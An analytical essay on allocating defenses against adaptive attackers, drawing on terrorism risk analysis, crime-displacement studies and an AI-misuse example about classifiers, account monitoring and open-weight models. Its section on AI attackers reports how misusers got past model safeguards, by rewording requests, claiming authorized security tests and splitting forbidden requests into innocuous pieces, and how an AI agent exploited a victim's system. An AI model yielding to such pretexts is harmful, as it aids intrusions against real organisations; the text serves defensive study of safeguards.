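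In another case, the attacker has little idea what would work and attempts whichever attack the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking self-fulfilling, so a random ranking would predict the attack as well as one made by experts. The experts might give identical estimates in both cases, but the true risk of each attack would differ because it depends on how the attacker chooses.

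No pump behaves like this, but both cases require the attacker to see the ranking and use it. If the experts know that the attacker always picks the middle entry, they can privately give that attack a probability of 1, even though their published ranking is wrong. They could also publish a forecast that all five attacks are equally likely. The attacker's rule would then not select any attack, and if the attacker chose at random instead, the forecast would be accurate. The self-defeating case therefore rules out an accurate published ranking with a definite order, but not every probability for the attacker's choice.

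The self-fulfilling case does not rule out probabilities either, since the forecast is correct. But its success is not evidence of the experts' skill, and a different forecast would have led to a different attack. An AI company that publishes a ranking of its safeguards could influence misusers in either way. Keeping the ranking private avoids this problem, though misusers can still learn about the safeguards by running into them.

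### Attackers who learn before they act

Keeping the analysis secret does not help if attackers can gather their own information. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who watches conditions change from day to day and strikes only when the chance of success is at least p. A patient attacker sets p high, and so waits longer and succeeds more often.

Suppose each day's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attacker with p = 0.5 strikes on half of all days and succeeds 75% of the time. One with p = 0.9 strikes on a tenth of days and succeeds 95% of the time. Both face the same defenses, and an attack on an average day would succeed with probability 0.5. An analyst who used that average as the vulnerability would underestimate both attackers' success rates, because both strike only on days when their chances are better than average.

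Brown and Cox's main example concerns a choice of defenses. An attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance, but not both. A successful attack kills 1 million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which reduces the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, not about the number of deaths. (The paper's text swaps A and B in a few places, and the figures below follow its original set-up.)

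On these numbers the attacker should choose B, so the defender should protect heavily against B. Expected deaths are then 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender protects lightly against both.

But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. With probability 0.6 it will, and the attacker carries it out. With probability 0.4 it won't, and the attacker tries A instead, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Without any defense, expected deaths would be 600,000 from B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 120,000 from A. Heavy protection against B saves nine-tenths of the 600,000, or 540,000 lives. Light protection against both saves four-fifths of the total 720,000, or 576,000 lives. Light protection against both is now the best defense, even though neither side's initial beliefs about A and B have changed.

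Research has this effect only if it can reverse the attacker's preference. If the attacker could learn only whether B's chance of success was 0.8 or 0.4, and whether A's was 0.35 or 0.25, they would choose B in every case, and heavy protection against B would be right after all.

Assuming that the attacker ignores the number of deaths simplifies the analysis, because the defenses then never influence the choice of plan. The assumption also favors heavy protection against B. If B were heavily protected, an attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible and could see the defenses would choose A, and expected deaths would be 300,000. Light protection against both plans would limit expected deaths to 120,000 without research and 144,000 with it, so spreading the defense would be better in either case.

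The example counts only against probabilities that ignore what the attacker will learn. The defender does not know what the research will show, but can still work out that the attacker will choose B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Brown and Cox do this calculation themselves, and they say they do not consider it impossible to model an attacker's future information, for example with decision trees or game trees. They object that analysts skip this step and base probabilities on their own information. Ezell and colleagues, who recommend using several kinds of model, could accept most of that.

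The vulnerability needs to be corrected along with the threat. An attacker who has checked that B will work succeeds every time, so P(S | A) for plan B is now 1 instead of 0.6. An analyst who changed the threat to 0.6 but kept the old vulnerability would estimate the chance of a successful attack with B at 0.36, when it is 0.6.

The AI example changes in a similar way if misusers can test the classifier. Suppose the 80% who can use any pathway can find out, with no expense, effort or risk to their accounts, whether the classifier will let their request through. Half the time it does, and they continue on pathway 1, where they only have to get past monitoring and their chance of success is 0.8. Otherwise they turn to the open-weight model, where their chance is 0.30. Their overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55, up from 0.40, and the risk rises from 0.37 to 0.49.

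If the company then hardens the classifier so that it misses one request in twenty, their chance falls to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.325 and the risk falls to 0.31, a gain of 0.18. The check that stops a quarter of attempts on every pathway would gain a quarter of 0.49, or about 0.12, if misusers cannot test it in advance, so hardening the classifier is better. Without testing, the check was better if all the misusers on pathway 1 switched, with a gain of 0.0925 compared with 0.08. The company could therefore know every success probability exactly and still choose the wrong safeguard because it did not know what misusers could find out.

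### Success rates that depend on who attacks

Brown and Cox's remaining example uses the invented records in which type B attacks look harder than type A only because of who makes them. Type A makes up 52% of past attacks and type B 48%. Multiplying these shares by the pooled success rates of 46% and 11% gives 0.24 for A and 0.05 for B. If the consequences are equal, the formula ranks A as a much larger risk than B, so a defender with money for one improvement would harden A. This backfires because B works about twice as well as A for both elite and ordinary attackers.

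How badly the hardening backfires depends on why elite attackers rarely used B before. The attacker in the two-plan case, who always takes the option most likely to succeed, would have used B all along. If suitable opportunities for B are rare, most elite attackers could not switch to it after the hardening, and the harm would be much smaller than a calculation from the success rates alone would give. Brown and Cox mention that costs, resources and local opportunities influence attackers' decisions, but they leave these factors out of the calculation.

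This case does not rule out probabilities in principle. An analyst who knew which attackers were elite could separate the records, estimate where each group would go and get the right answer. Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, made a related point in reply, that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have. The defender could not discover that there are two groups by thinking harder about the pooled records.

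Brown and Cox add a mathematical version of this answer. If attackers can distinguish situations that look identical to the defender, their actions may not be a function of what the defender knows, and the defender's information alone may not determine the probabilities of those actions. That is correct, but the defender can still assign probabilities by judging how likely each situation is. The defender in the two-plan case does this by assigning a probability of 0.6 to the research showing that B will work. The difficulty arises when the defender does not know which situations to consider.

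The letter also objected that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would scale to real terrorism problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample can refute a general claim. One counterexample does refute the claim that the formula is reliable in general, but it doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice.

### Choosing a defense without a single probability

In the two-plan case, the defender may not know what research the attacker can do. If the attacker can do none, it always chooses B. If it can research B, it chooses A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. If it can research both plans, and prefers A when both would work, it chooses A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.42, and no attack with probability 0.28. Brown and Cox call such a collection of probabilities, all consistent with what the defender knows, an uncertainty set.

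They recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defense whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. This table shows the expected deaths for each combination.

| Defense | No useful research | Research on B | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

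Light protection against both has the smallest worst case, at 144,000 expected deaths. But if the attacker turns out to be unable to do any research, it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than a less cautious choice would.

The table also shows that when the attacker can research both plans, the probability of a successful attack is 0.72, the same as with research on B alone and higher than the 0.60 without research. This corrects a remark by Brown and Cox that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans. The probability of an attack does fall, from 1 to 0.72, but the attacker gives up only the attempts that would have failed, so every remaining attack succeeds.

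An analyst in the tradition of Ezell and colleagues could instead give each column a probability. If only the first two columns are possible, heavy protection against B results in fewer expected deaths unless the attacker's chance of being able to research B exceeds 62.5%. An analyst who put that chance at 50% would protect heavily against B, while the robust rule would still protect against both. Which choice is better depends on whether the 50% is a meaningful estimate.

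Brown and Cox doubt that it would. They cite Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, which they summarize as showing that experts' probabilities for what other nations or leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. They also quote an evaluation of a US military system for predicting crises. Simple statistical models came close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision by relying on what had happened before, which also made them miss every new outbreak of conflict. This is a reason for care in scoring forecasts, but it isn't evidence about expert judgment because it concerns statistical models. Tetlock's work is more relevant, though predicting a political leader's actions differs from judging whether an attacker could test a particular defense.

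The National Research Council reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency cut the weight it gave to threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some grant programs, so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers.

The robust rule doesn't need a single probability, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in the set. The AI example shows how much can depend on that decision. The table gives the remaining risk after the company either hardens the classifier or adds the check on every pathway.

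| How misusers respond | Hardened classifier | Check on every pathway |
|---|---|---|
| They stay on their old pathways | 0.082 | 0.278 |
| They switch without testing the classifier | 0.290 | 0.278 |
| They test the classifier, then choose | 0.310 | 0.368 |

With all three responses in the set, the worst case is 0.310 for the hardened classifier and 0.368 for the check, so the company should harden the classifier. If the analyst had not thought of testing and had left out the last row, the worst cases would be 0.290 and 0.278, and the company would choose the check under the same rule.

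## How often adversaries have switched when one route was closed

Whether the company should harden the classifier or pay for the check on every pathway depends on how misusers would respond. Good evidence would let an analyst rule out some responses instead of planning for all of them. The closest evidence comes from studies of terrorism and ordinary crime that compare incidents before and after defenders closed one route. For AI misuse, security analysts have begun to report which models attackers use, but mostly without counts.

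### Metal detectors and hijackings

US airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. William Landes found in a 1978 study that far fewer hijackings occurred over the next three years, according to Bocchino in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*. But a count of hijackings cannot show whether terrorists switched to something else, so Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied several kinds of attack together. They used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism, which involves people or institutions from more than one country.

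Enders and Sandler used vector autoregression, which has one equation for each kind of attack. The kidnapping equation, for instance, predicts the number of kidnappings in a quarter from the numbers of kidnappings, hijackings and other attacks in recent quarters. They combined this with intervention analysis, which adds a variable that equals 0 before a policy starts and 1 afterwards. The variable's coefficient in each equation estimates how much the policy raised or lowered that kind of attack, after allowing for earlier attacks. If a policy aimed at hijackings has a positive coefficient in the kidnapping equation, that suggests terrorists switched to kidnapping.

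Metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers occupy a building and hold hostages. Fortifying US embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations, because terrorists attacked embassy staff outside the grounds instead.

Bocchino reports that Enders found that each hijacking prevented was replaced by one other complex operation, such as a kidnapping. On that estimate, the detectors reduced hijackings but not the total number of incidents. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention practices, describes a similar result from a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley. They pooled five studies of airport security and found about 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant. Four of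 the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so the studies are closer to repeated analyses of one episode than to five independent tests.

A switch can also increase harm even if the number of incidents stays the same. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, so the switch from hijacking to kidnapping may have left people worse off.

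It is less clear that the same people switched. Criminologists who analyzed 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide from 1931 to 2003 found that attempts became less likely once metal detectors and police at checkpoints made arrest more certain. Attempts to divert planes to Cuba also fell after Cuba made hijacking a crime. But the policies significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings. Someone who wants to hijack a plane to get to Cuba gains nothing by kidnapping a diplomat instead, so many of these would-be hijackers probably gave up.

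This makes the one-for-one estimate harder to interpret. If the detectors mainly stopped people who were not terrorists, something else may have caused at least part of the rise in kidnappings. But terrorist hijackings may have been too rare for a real reduction to be statistically significant. Totals for each kind of attack cannot resolve this, because they do not show whether individual groups switched methods.

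Bandyopadhyay and Sandler still consider this kind of switching the main drawback of defensive measures. Sandler also worked on the 1993 study, so their survey is not independent of it, and they write only that terrorists "appeared" to substitute other hostage-taking for hijackings. They also describe a slower response, in which terrorists found ways around the detectors, such as plastic guns, and hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981. Some hijackers on US East Coast routes threatened to ignite bottles of supposedly flammable liquid. An evaluation that stopped after three years would have missed this return to hijacking.

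Enders concluded that governments do better to cut off terrorists' money, weapons and recruits, because this hinders every kind of attack. The check on every pathway in the AI example has the same advantage. But going after terrorists directly can provoke them. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that attacks on US and British interests jumped in the three months after the 1986 US raid on Libya, then returned to their earlier average within about a year.

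### Displacement of ordinary crime

Criminologists have looked for displacement much more often than terrorism researchers, and they usually find less of it. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding to commit. They looked for displacement and for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in places or ways the measure did not target. Diffusion can happen if offenders overestimate how far a measure extends, much as misusers might overestimate how much a classifier covers.

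Most evaluations allowed checks for more than one type of displacement, such as a shift to nearby streets or to other kinds of crime. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009) gives the results for each type.

| What offenders might change | Number of checks | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
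| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| Total | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, diffusion appeared about as often as displacement, but this is because nearly half of the checks concerned place, where diffusion was the more common of the two. In the other 300, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. A misuser who leaves a hosted model for an open-weight one is changing tactics more than location, so the reassuring result for nearby streets may not apply. Only 49 checks concerned tactics, though, and researchers found displacement in 11 of them and diffusion in 6.

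The 26% is the share of checks in which researchers saw signs of displacement, whether a few offenders had moved or nearly all of them, so it is not a displacement fraction. Guerette and Bowers could compare displaced crime with prevented crime in only 13 of the studies, and on average less crime was displaced than prevented. The review therefore gives no reliable figure for how often displacement was complete. An earlier review, published by the criminologist John Eck in 1993, found substantial displacement in only 9% of 33 studies. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* to Guerette's guide warns that many of the evaluations behind the table had designs too weak for confident conclusions.

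Even a good count of incidents would not give the displacement fraction directly, because misusers who switch may succeed less often on the new pathway. In an example from Guerette, crime falls by 100 in the target area and rises by 50 in a comparison area, a net reduction of 50. This does not necessarily mean that half of the offenders moved. In the AI example, when all the misusers on pathway 1 move, successful attempts there fall by 32 per 100 while those on pathway 2 rise by only 24. The ratio of the rise to the fall is 0.75, even though the displacement fraction is 1.

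Evaluations that check only neighboring streets can also miss offenders who go further away. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep et al., 2014), addressed this by looking at measures that covered medium-sized or large areas. It included 43 quasi-experimental studies, which compare areas without randomly assigning them to treatment, and again found that displacement was uncommon.

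Interviews come closer to measuring what individual offenders do. Bennett and Wright asked burglars in the early 1980s what they did when something prevented a burglary, and 43% said they would look for another opportunity. Some of the others took it as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. If misusers on pathway 1 moved at that rate after the company hardened the classifier, the gain would be about 0.20, twice the 0.0925 from the check on every pathway. But the burglars were describing how they reacted to a single failed attempt, and a permanent obstacle might lead more of them to change their habits or quit.

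The findings on burglary and terrorism probably differ largely because burglars and terrorists have different motives and alternatives. Many burglars take opportunities in places they know, and finding new ones elsewhere takes effort and adds risk. A terrorist group with a political aim can pursue it by several methods. Misusers of AI probably include both sorts of people. Someone who idly asks a chatbot for malware may lose interest after a refusal, while a ransomware gang has income at stake and can download another model.

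Police operations against malware services offer a closer parallel to AI. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how criminals moved to Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords and other data, after police disrupted its competitors. When police took down Rhadamanthys too, in November 2025, its customers had to look for alternatives again. Switching took time and effort because they had to rebuild their attacks around new tools. Some services came back, including Bumblebee, which went down in May 2024 and had returned by October. Uren does not report what share of customers moved, so this case doesn't provide a displacement fraction either.

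### What attackers who use AI have done

In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported on a presentation by analysts from Google and Accenture at a security conference in Las Vegas. The analysts said criminal and state-aligned groups were turning to open-weight models to avoid the guardrails that developers were tightening on leading models. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, suggested that attackers would rather not run a complex operation where a provider might be watching. If so, account monitoring may drive some misusers away even when it rarely catches them.

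Three months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the agency found attackers combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or with access from "illegal API resellers". An API is the interface that other software uses to send requests to a hosted model.

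The three-pathway example leaves out resold access, in which misusers reach a hosted model through a reseller. The model's classifier can still block their requests, but the provider may see only the reseller's account, and a ban may not stop the person behind the request. Better account monitoring could therefore push misusers towards resellers, whereas a better classifier would also affect the resellers' customers.

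Attackers do not always need the newest models. The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly hand decisions to AI agents. Johnson quotes CrowdStrike's Eric Loui as saying that older open models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many of these groups, and that the models' safeguards are easy to overcome. In one attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

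These reports show that attackers use open-weight models, but they are weaker evidence that guardrails caused the change. The analysts from Google and Accenture say they did, but Cybersecurity Dive gives no numbers to support this. The NCSC emphasizes speed and low cost, which would attract people to open models even if hosted ones had no safeguards. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency also credits the hacking software itself with making attackers faster and more thorough. Some of the rise could therefore come from new attackers, or from existing ones doing more, rather than from anyone leaving a hosted model.

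Evidence also suggests that many misusers stay with commercial models. The security company Check Point studied criminal forums in January and February 2026 and found plenty of interest in running models privately, but much disappointment with the results. Suitable hardware cost from $5,000 to more than $50,000, and the models made things up and could not handle long inputs. Even experienced sellers of hacking tools called private models a burden. Forum members kept using commercial platforms. They compared providers' restrictions, exchanged advice on avoiding bans, and split forbidden requests into harmless-looking pieces. In the AI example, this corresponds to working harder on pathway 1.

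Uren describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who got around safeguards with very little effort. He used two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker toned down the request and insisted that the work was an authorized security test, and this always worked. He never faced a strong safeguard, so the case doesn't show how he would have responded to one. Uren thinks the hacker could now automate his attacks just as well with an open-weight model on his own machine.

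Check Point's findings are also from early 2026, before some of the stronger open-weight models came out. The hardware costs apply only to people who run a model themselves. Others can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, often very cheaply, but must trust that company not to watch them.

Many misusers may combine pathways rather than choose one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that they may use different models at different stages of an operation, and gives the example of a Chinese influence operator. A misuser might write phishing emails with a hosted model and use an open-weight one only for the steps that the hosted model refuses. Hardening the classifier would then move only those steps elsewhere. The provider would still see an active account and might wrongly conclude that the misuser had not switched.

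### How far open-weight models lag behind

If misusers do switch to an open-weight model, the remaining risk depends on how useful that model is to them. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute had earlier found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

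AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a software vulnerability, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, matched a closed model released five months earlier.

The other tests used simulated computer networks. In one, a model has to complete 32 steps to attack a corporate network with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best closed models even when it came out. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

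Safeguards were barely an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the short tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A misuser who can buy dozens of attempts for the price of one may accept a lower chance of success on each. The AI example doesn't account for this because it gives everyone a single attempt.

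The number of months by which open-weight models lag closed ones does not convert directly into a success probability. If last year's closed models could already carry out an attack, an open-weight model may now do it equally well, and hardening the classifier would gain nothing if all misusers switched. If only the newest closed models can carry it out, blocked misusers may have no useful alternative, and hardening keeps most of its value until open-weight models catch up. A company could therefore rank the same classifier first for one kind of attack and low for another, and would need to revise both rankings every few months.

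The lag may also be longer for the most recent advances. When two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, appeared in April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. It cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes a later test by AISI and its US counterpart. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models on offensive tasks. It also helped develop exploits without refusing.

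AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put the overall gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months. The range for hacking is similar, but the overall gap does not measure how useful open-weight models are for a particular harm, such as planning a biological attack. AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities.

### What a provider can see

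Companies that run hosted models have the most detailed records of misuse, but only of misuse on their own services. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified 13,873 observed actions using a standard catalog of hacking techniques. The records show what people asked for. For example, 69% of the accounts used AI to develop attack tools such as malware, while 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

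Anthropic first had to detect the activity, and Guru and colleagues then selected the banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample of misusers. The sample omits misusers who evaded detection, switched to an open-weight model before attracting attention, or heard about the safeguards and never signed up. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of people, since someone can open a new account after a ban.

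This selection makes even simple trends hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues scored each account for risk, and the share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They attribute the rise mainly to attackers using AI for more dangerous work, but say better detection may have contributed. Departures could also raise the share. If 33 of 100 accounts had a medium or higher score and 41 of the other 67 left for open-weight models, the share among those remaining would be 33 of 59, or 56%, although nobody had become more dangerous. There is no evidence that this happened, but the percentages alone cannot rule it out.

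For the same reason, if recorded misuse falls after a company improves its classifier, the company cannot tell from the fall whether the misusers moved elsewhere, gave up or learned to hide.

None of this evidence measures a displacement fraction for a particular AI safeguard. To estimate one, researchers would have to identify a group of misusers before the safeguard changed and then find out which of them continued elsewhere. Evidence from victims and from attackers' own machines could help, because it does not depend on one provider. Security researchers knew that the hacker in Addis Ababa used models from two companies because they had a copy of his working files. But he was careless enough to edit his résumé on the server he was attacking from. A sample of attackers who leave such evidence behind would overrepresent careless ones, who may be less likely than others to switch to a model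 that nobody can monitor.

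## Worst-case importance: judging a safeguard by the misuser's best remaining pathway

A company that hasn't measured the displacement fraction can still rank its safeguards by assuming the worst case, in which every misuser can use every pathway, knows each one's success probability and chooses the highest. The worst-case risk is therefore the highest success probability among the pathways, regardless of how many misusers used each one before. In the example, it is 0.40.

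**Worst-case importance** = highest success probability before the improvement − highest success probability after it

The table compares this measure with the gain at fixed shares when the company hardens one or more pathways to a success probability of 0.04.

| Hardened pathways | Gain with fixed shares | Highest remaining success probability | Worst-case importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
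| 2 | 0.039 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.327 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.330 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Unlike the gains with fixed shares, worst-case importances can't be summed across pathways. Hardening pathway 2 is worth nothing while pathway 1 still offers 0.40, but 0.20 once the company has hardened pathway 1. An analyst who scored each safeguard alone would therefore miss most of the value of hardening both.

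The measure does not account for how common each kind of misuser is. In the example, 15% of misusers cannot use the hosted model. If the company hardened only pathway 2, those misusers would fall back on pathway 3, and their success probability would drop from 0.30 to 0.10. That lowers the risk by 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, not by zero. Hardening pathway 1 lowers it by 0.08 rather than 0.10, because only 80% of misusers could use that pathway. An analyst who knows what each group can do should find the best pathway for each group and average the results. The single maximum is more useful when the company does not know the groups, or when it worries more about one capable misuser than about the average one.

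### The levelling rule

Usually the company has to divide a budget rather than accept or reject a single improvement. The minimax rule is to choose the defense that minimizes the opponent's best result. Here that means dividing the budget to minimize the probability of success on the misuser's best pathway.

Suppose the budget buys a total reduction of 0.20 in success probability, which the company can split among the pathways. The first 0.10 should go to pathway 1, since nothing else lowers the maximum. Pathways 1 and 2 then both stand at 0.30. Lowering only one of them would not lower the maximum, because misusers would take the other. The company should therefore split the remaining 0.10 equally between them, which brings each to 0.25. Pathway 3 gets no money and stays at 0.10.

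This is the levelling rule: strengthen the most attractive pathway until it is only as attractive as the next, then keep them equal. To see why no other split does better, pick any target level θ. To bring the maximum down to θ, the company must lower every pathway above θ by at least the difference, and it need not touch the others. The lowest level it can afford is therefore the one at which these differences use up the budget:

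**Budget** = sum of (pᵢ − θ) over all pathways with pᵢ above θ

For a budget of 0.20, this gives (0.40 − θ) + (0.30 − θ) = 0.20, so θ = 0.25. Returns diminish as the budget grows. Until the budget reaches 0.10, each 0.01 of reduction lowers the maximum by 0.01. Between 0.10 and 0.50, it lowers the maximum by half as much, because the company has to reduce two pathways at once. At 0.50 all three pathways are level at 0.10, and each further 0.01 lowers the maximum by a third of that amount.

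The next table gives the risk for the example's mix of misusers under three ways of allocating the 0.20. The proportional split reduces every success probability by a quarter.

| Use of the budget | Success probabilities | Risk if nobody switches | Risk if all take their best available pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on pathway 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Proportional | 0.30, 0.225, 0.075 | 0.2775 | 0.2775 |
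| Levelled | 0.25, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.2425 | 0.2425 |

An analyst who assumed fixed shares would spend everything on pathway 1 and expect a risk of 0.21, but the risk would be 0.29 if all the misusers on that pathway switched. Levelling gives 0.2425 in both cases, because misusers gain nothing by moving between two equally good pathways. The company can predict this result without knowing the displacement fraction, d, but needs d to know whether levelling was the better choice. Spending everything on pathway 1 leaves a risk of 0.21 + 0.08 × d, which is below 0.2425 if fewer than about 41% of the misusers on that pathway move. That threshold is close to the 43% of burglars who told interviewers they would look for another opportunity, so the evidence from ordinary crime doesn't settle which choice is better.

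Economists and operations researchers worked out the general result for sites that terrorists might attack. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) assumes that each unit of protection at a site removes a fixed amount of damage. It finds that a defender facing chance events should concentrate money on the sites where it has the largest effect, while a defender facing an opponent should spread money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

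In the example, if the shares are fixed, a reduction on pathway 1 is always worth more than five times as much as the same reduction on pathway 2, so all the money should go to pathway 1. If misusers can switch pathways, that advantage ends once the two pathways are equal.

If lowering pathway 2 costs four times as much as lowering pathway 1, the same budget brings both down to 0.28 instead of 0.25. After the first 0.10 is spent on pathway 1, four-fifths of the rest goes to pathway 2 because it is harder to improve. For chance events the advice is the opposite, since poor value for money is a reason to spend elsewhere. If the company cannot make an open-weight model less useful to misusers, the rule is to stop lowering pathway 1 at 0.30.

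A levelled defense is also easy to extend if the defender has only one kind of resource. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, prove that such a defender never has to take protection away from a site when the budget grows. They also give a counterexample with two kinds of resource. Two sites would suffer damage of 2 and 1, and the defender puts a single unit of resource A at the larger site, which leaves damage of 1 at each. The defender then receives two units of resource B, each of which removes 0.8 at the larger site but only 0.2 at the smaller. The best response is to move A to the smaller site and use all of B at the larger, which leaves 0.4 at each. A defender who leaves A in place cannot get the damage at both sites below 0.68. An AI company whose classifier engineers and account investigators are not interchangeable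 could face the same problem when it hires more of one group.

### Whether it matters who moves first

In the calculations so far, the company chooses its defenses first and the misuser responds. Most models of attackers and defenders with several targets use this order, according to Hausken, Welburn and Zhuang (2025) in *Reviewing Game Theory and Risk and Reliability in Infrastructures and Networks*. This order suits hosted AI models fairly well, since misusers run into safeguards that are already in place.

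If a misuser instead had to announce a pathway before the company spent its 0.20, the company would spend all of it on that pathway. The misuser would then succeed with probability 0.20 on pathway 1 or 0.10 on pathway 2, both worse than the 0.25 available against a levelled defense. A misuser who keeps the choice secret and tosses a coin between the two pathways does better. Their average chance of success is 0.35 without any hardening, and every 0.01 the company spends on either pathway lowers it by 0.005. The full 0.20 therefore lowers that chance to 0.25, however the company divides it between the pathways.

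So the misuser can secure at least 0.25 and the company can hold the misuser to at most 0.25, which means neither gains from moving second. This is an instance of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Golany and colleagues apply it to a game where both sides choose at the same time, and the levelled defense is still the right one there.

The theorem requires that the defender can divide the budget freely or choose at random in secret. Suppose instead that the company can buy only one upgrade, which lowers the probability of successful misuse by 0.20 on either pathway 1 or pathway 2. If misusers can see which upgrade it bought, its best choice is to upgrade pathway 1, and misusers then use pathway 2 and succeed with probability 0.30. If the company could choose secretly, upgrading pathway 1 with probability 0.75, misusers' expected probability of success would be 0.25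 on either pathway. Secrecy would therefore lower their chance of success by 0.05, at least until they tested the safeguards.

### When some attackers do not respond

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, asked how much a defender loses by planning for an attacker who adapts when the actual attacker may not. They divided the $675 million that the US government gave to cities for security in 2004 among 47 urban areas. Potential losses ranged from $413 million in New York to $0.2 million in Fresno. In the case described here, each additional $1 million spent on a city cuts an attack's chance of success there by about 1%.

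Against an attacker who always picks the largest expected loss, the best plan equalizes the expected loss across six cities at $20.9 million each. New York gets about $298 million, Chicago $171 million and San Francisco $100 million. Boston gets nothing because its expected loss would be only $18 million even if unprotected. If the defender instead believes that the attacker will hit New York or Chicago with equal probability, whatever the defenses, the best plan is to spend about $400 million on New York and the rest on Chicago, which lowers the expected loss to $7.5 million. If that belief is wrong, the attacker goes to unprotected San Francisco and the loss is $57 million.

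The levelled plan costs $20.9 million against either kind of attacker. The concentrated plan costs $7.5 million against a non-adaptive attacker and $57 million against an adaptive one, so it is better on average only if the chance of a non-adaptive attacker exceeds 73%. This was the lowest threshold in Shan and Zhuang's twelve base cases. When they varied the budget, it fell as low as 58%, and they acknowledge that it can drop below 50% in extreme cases.

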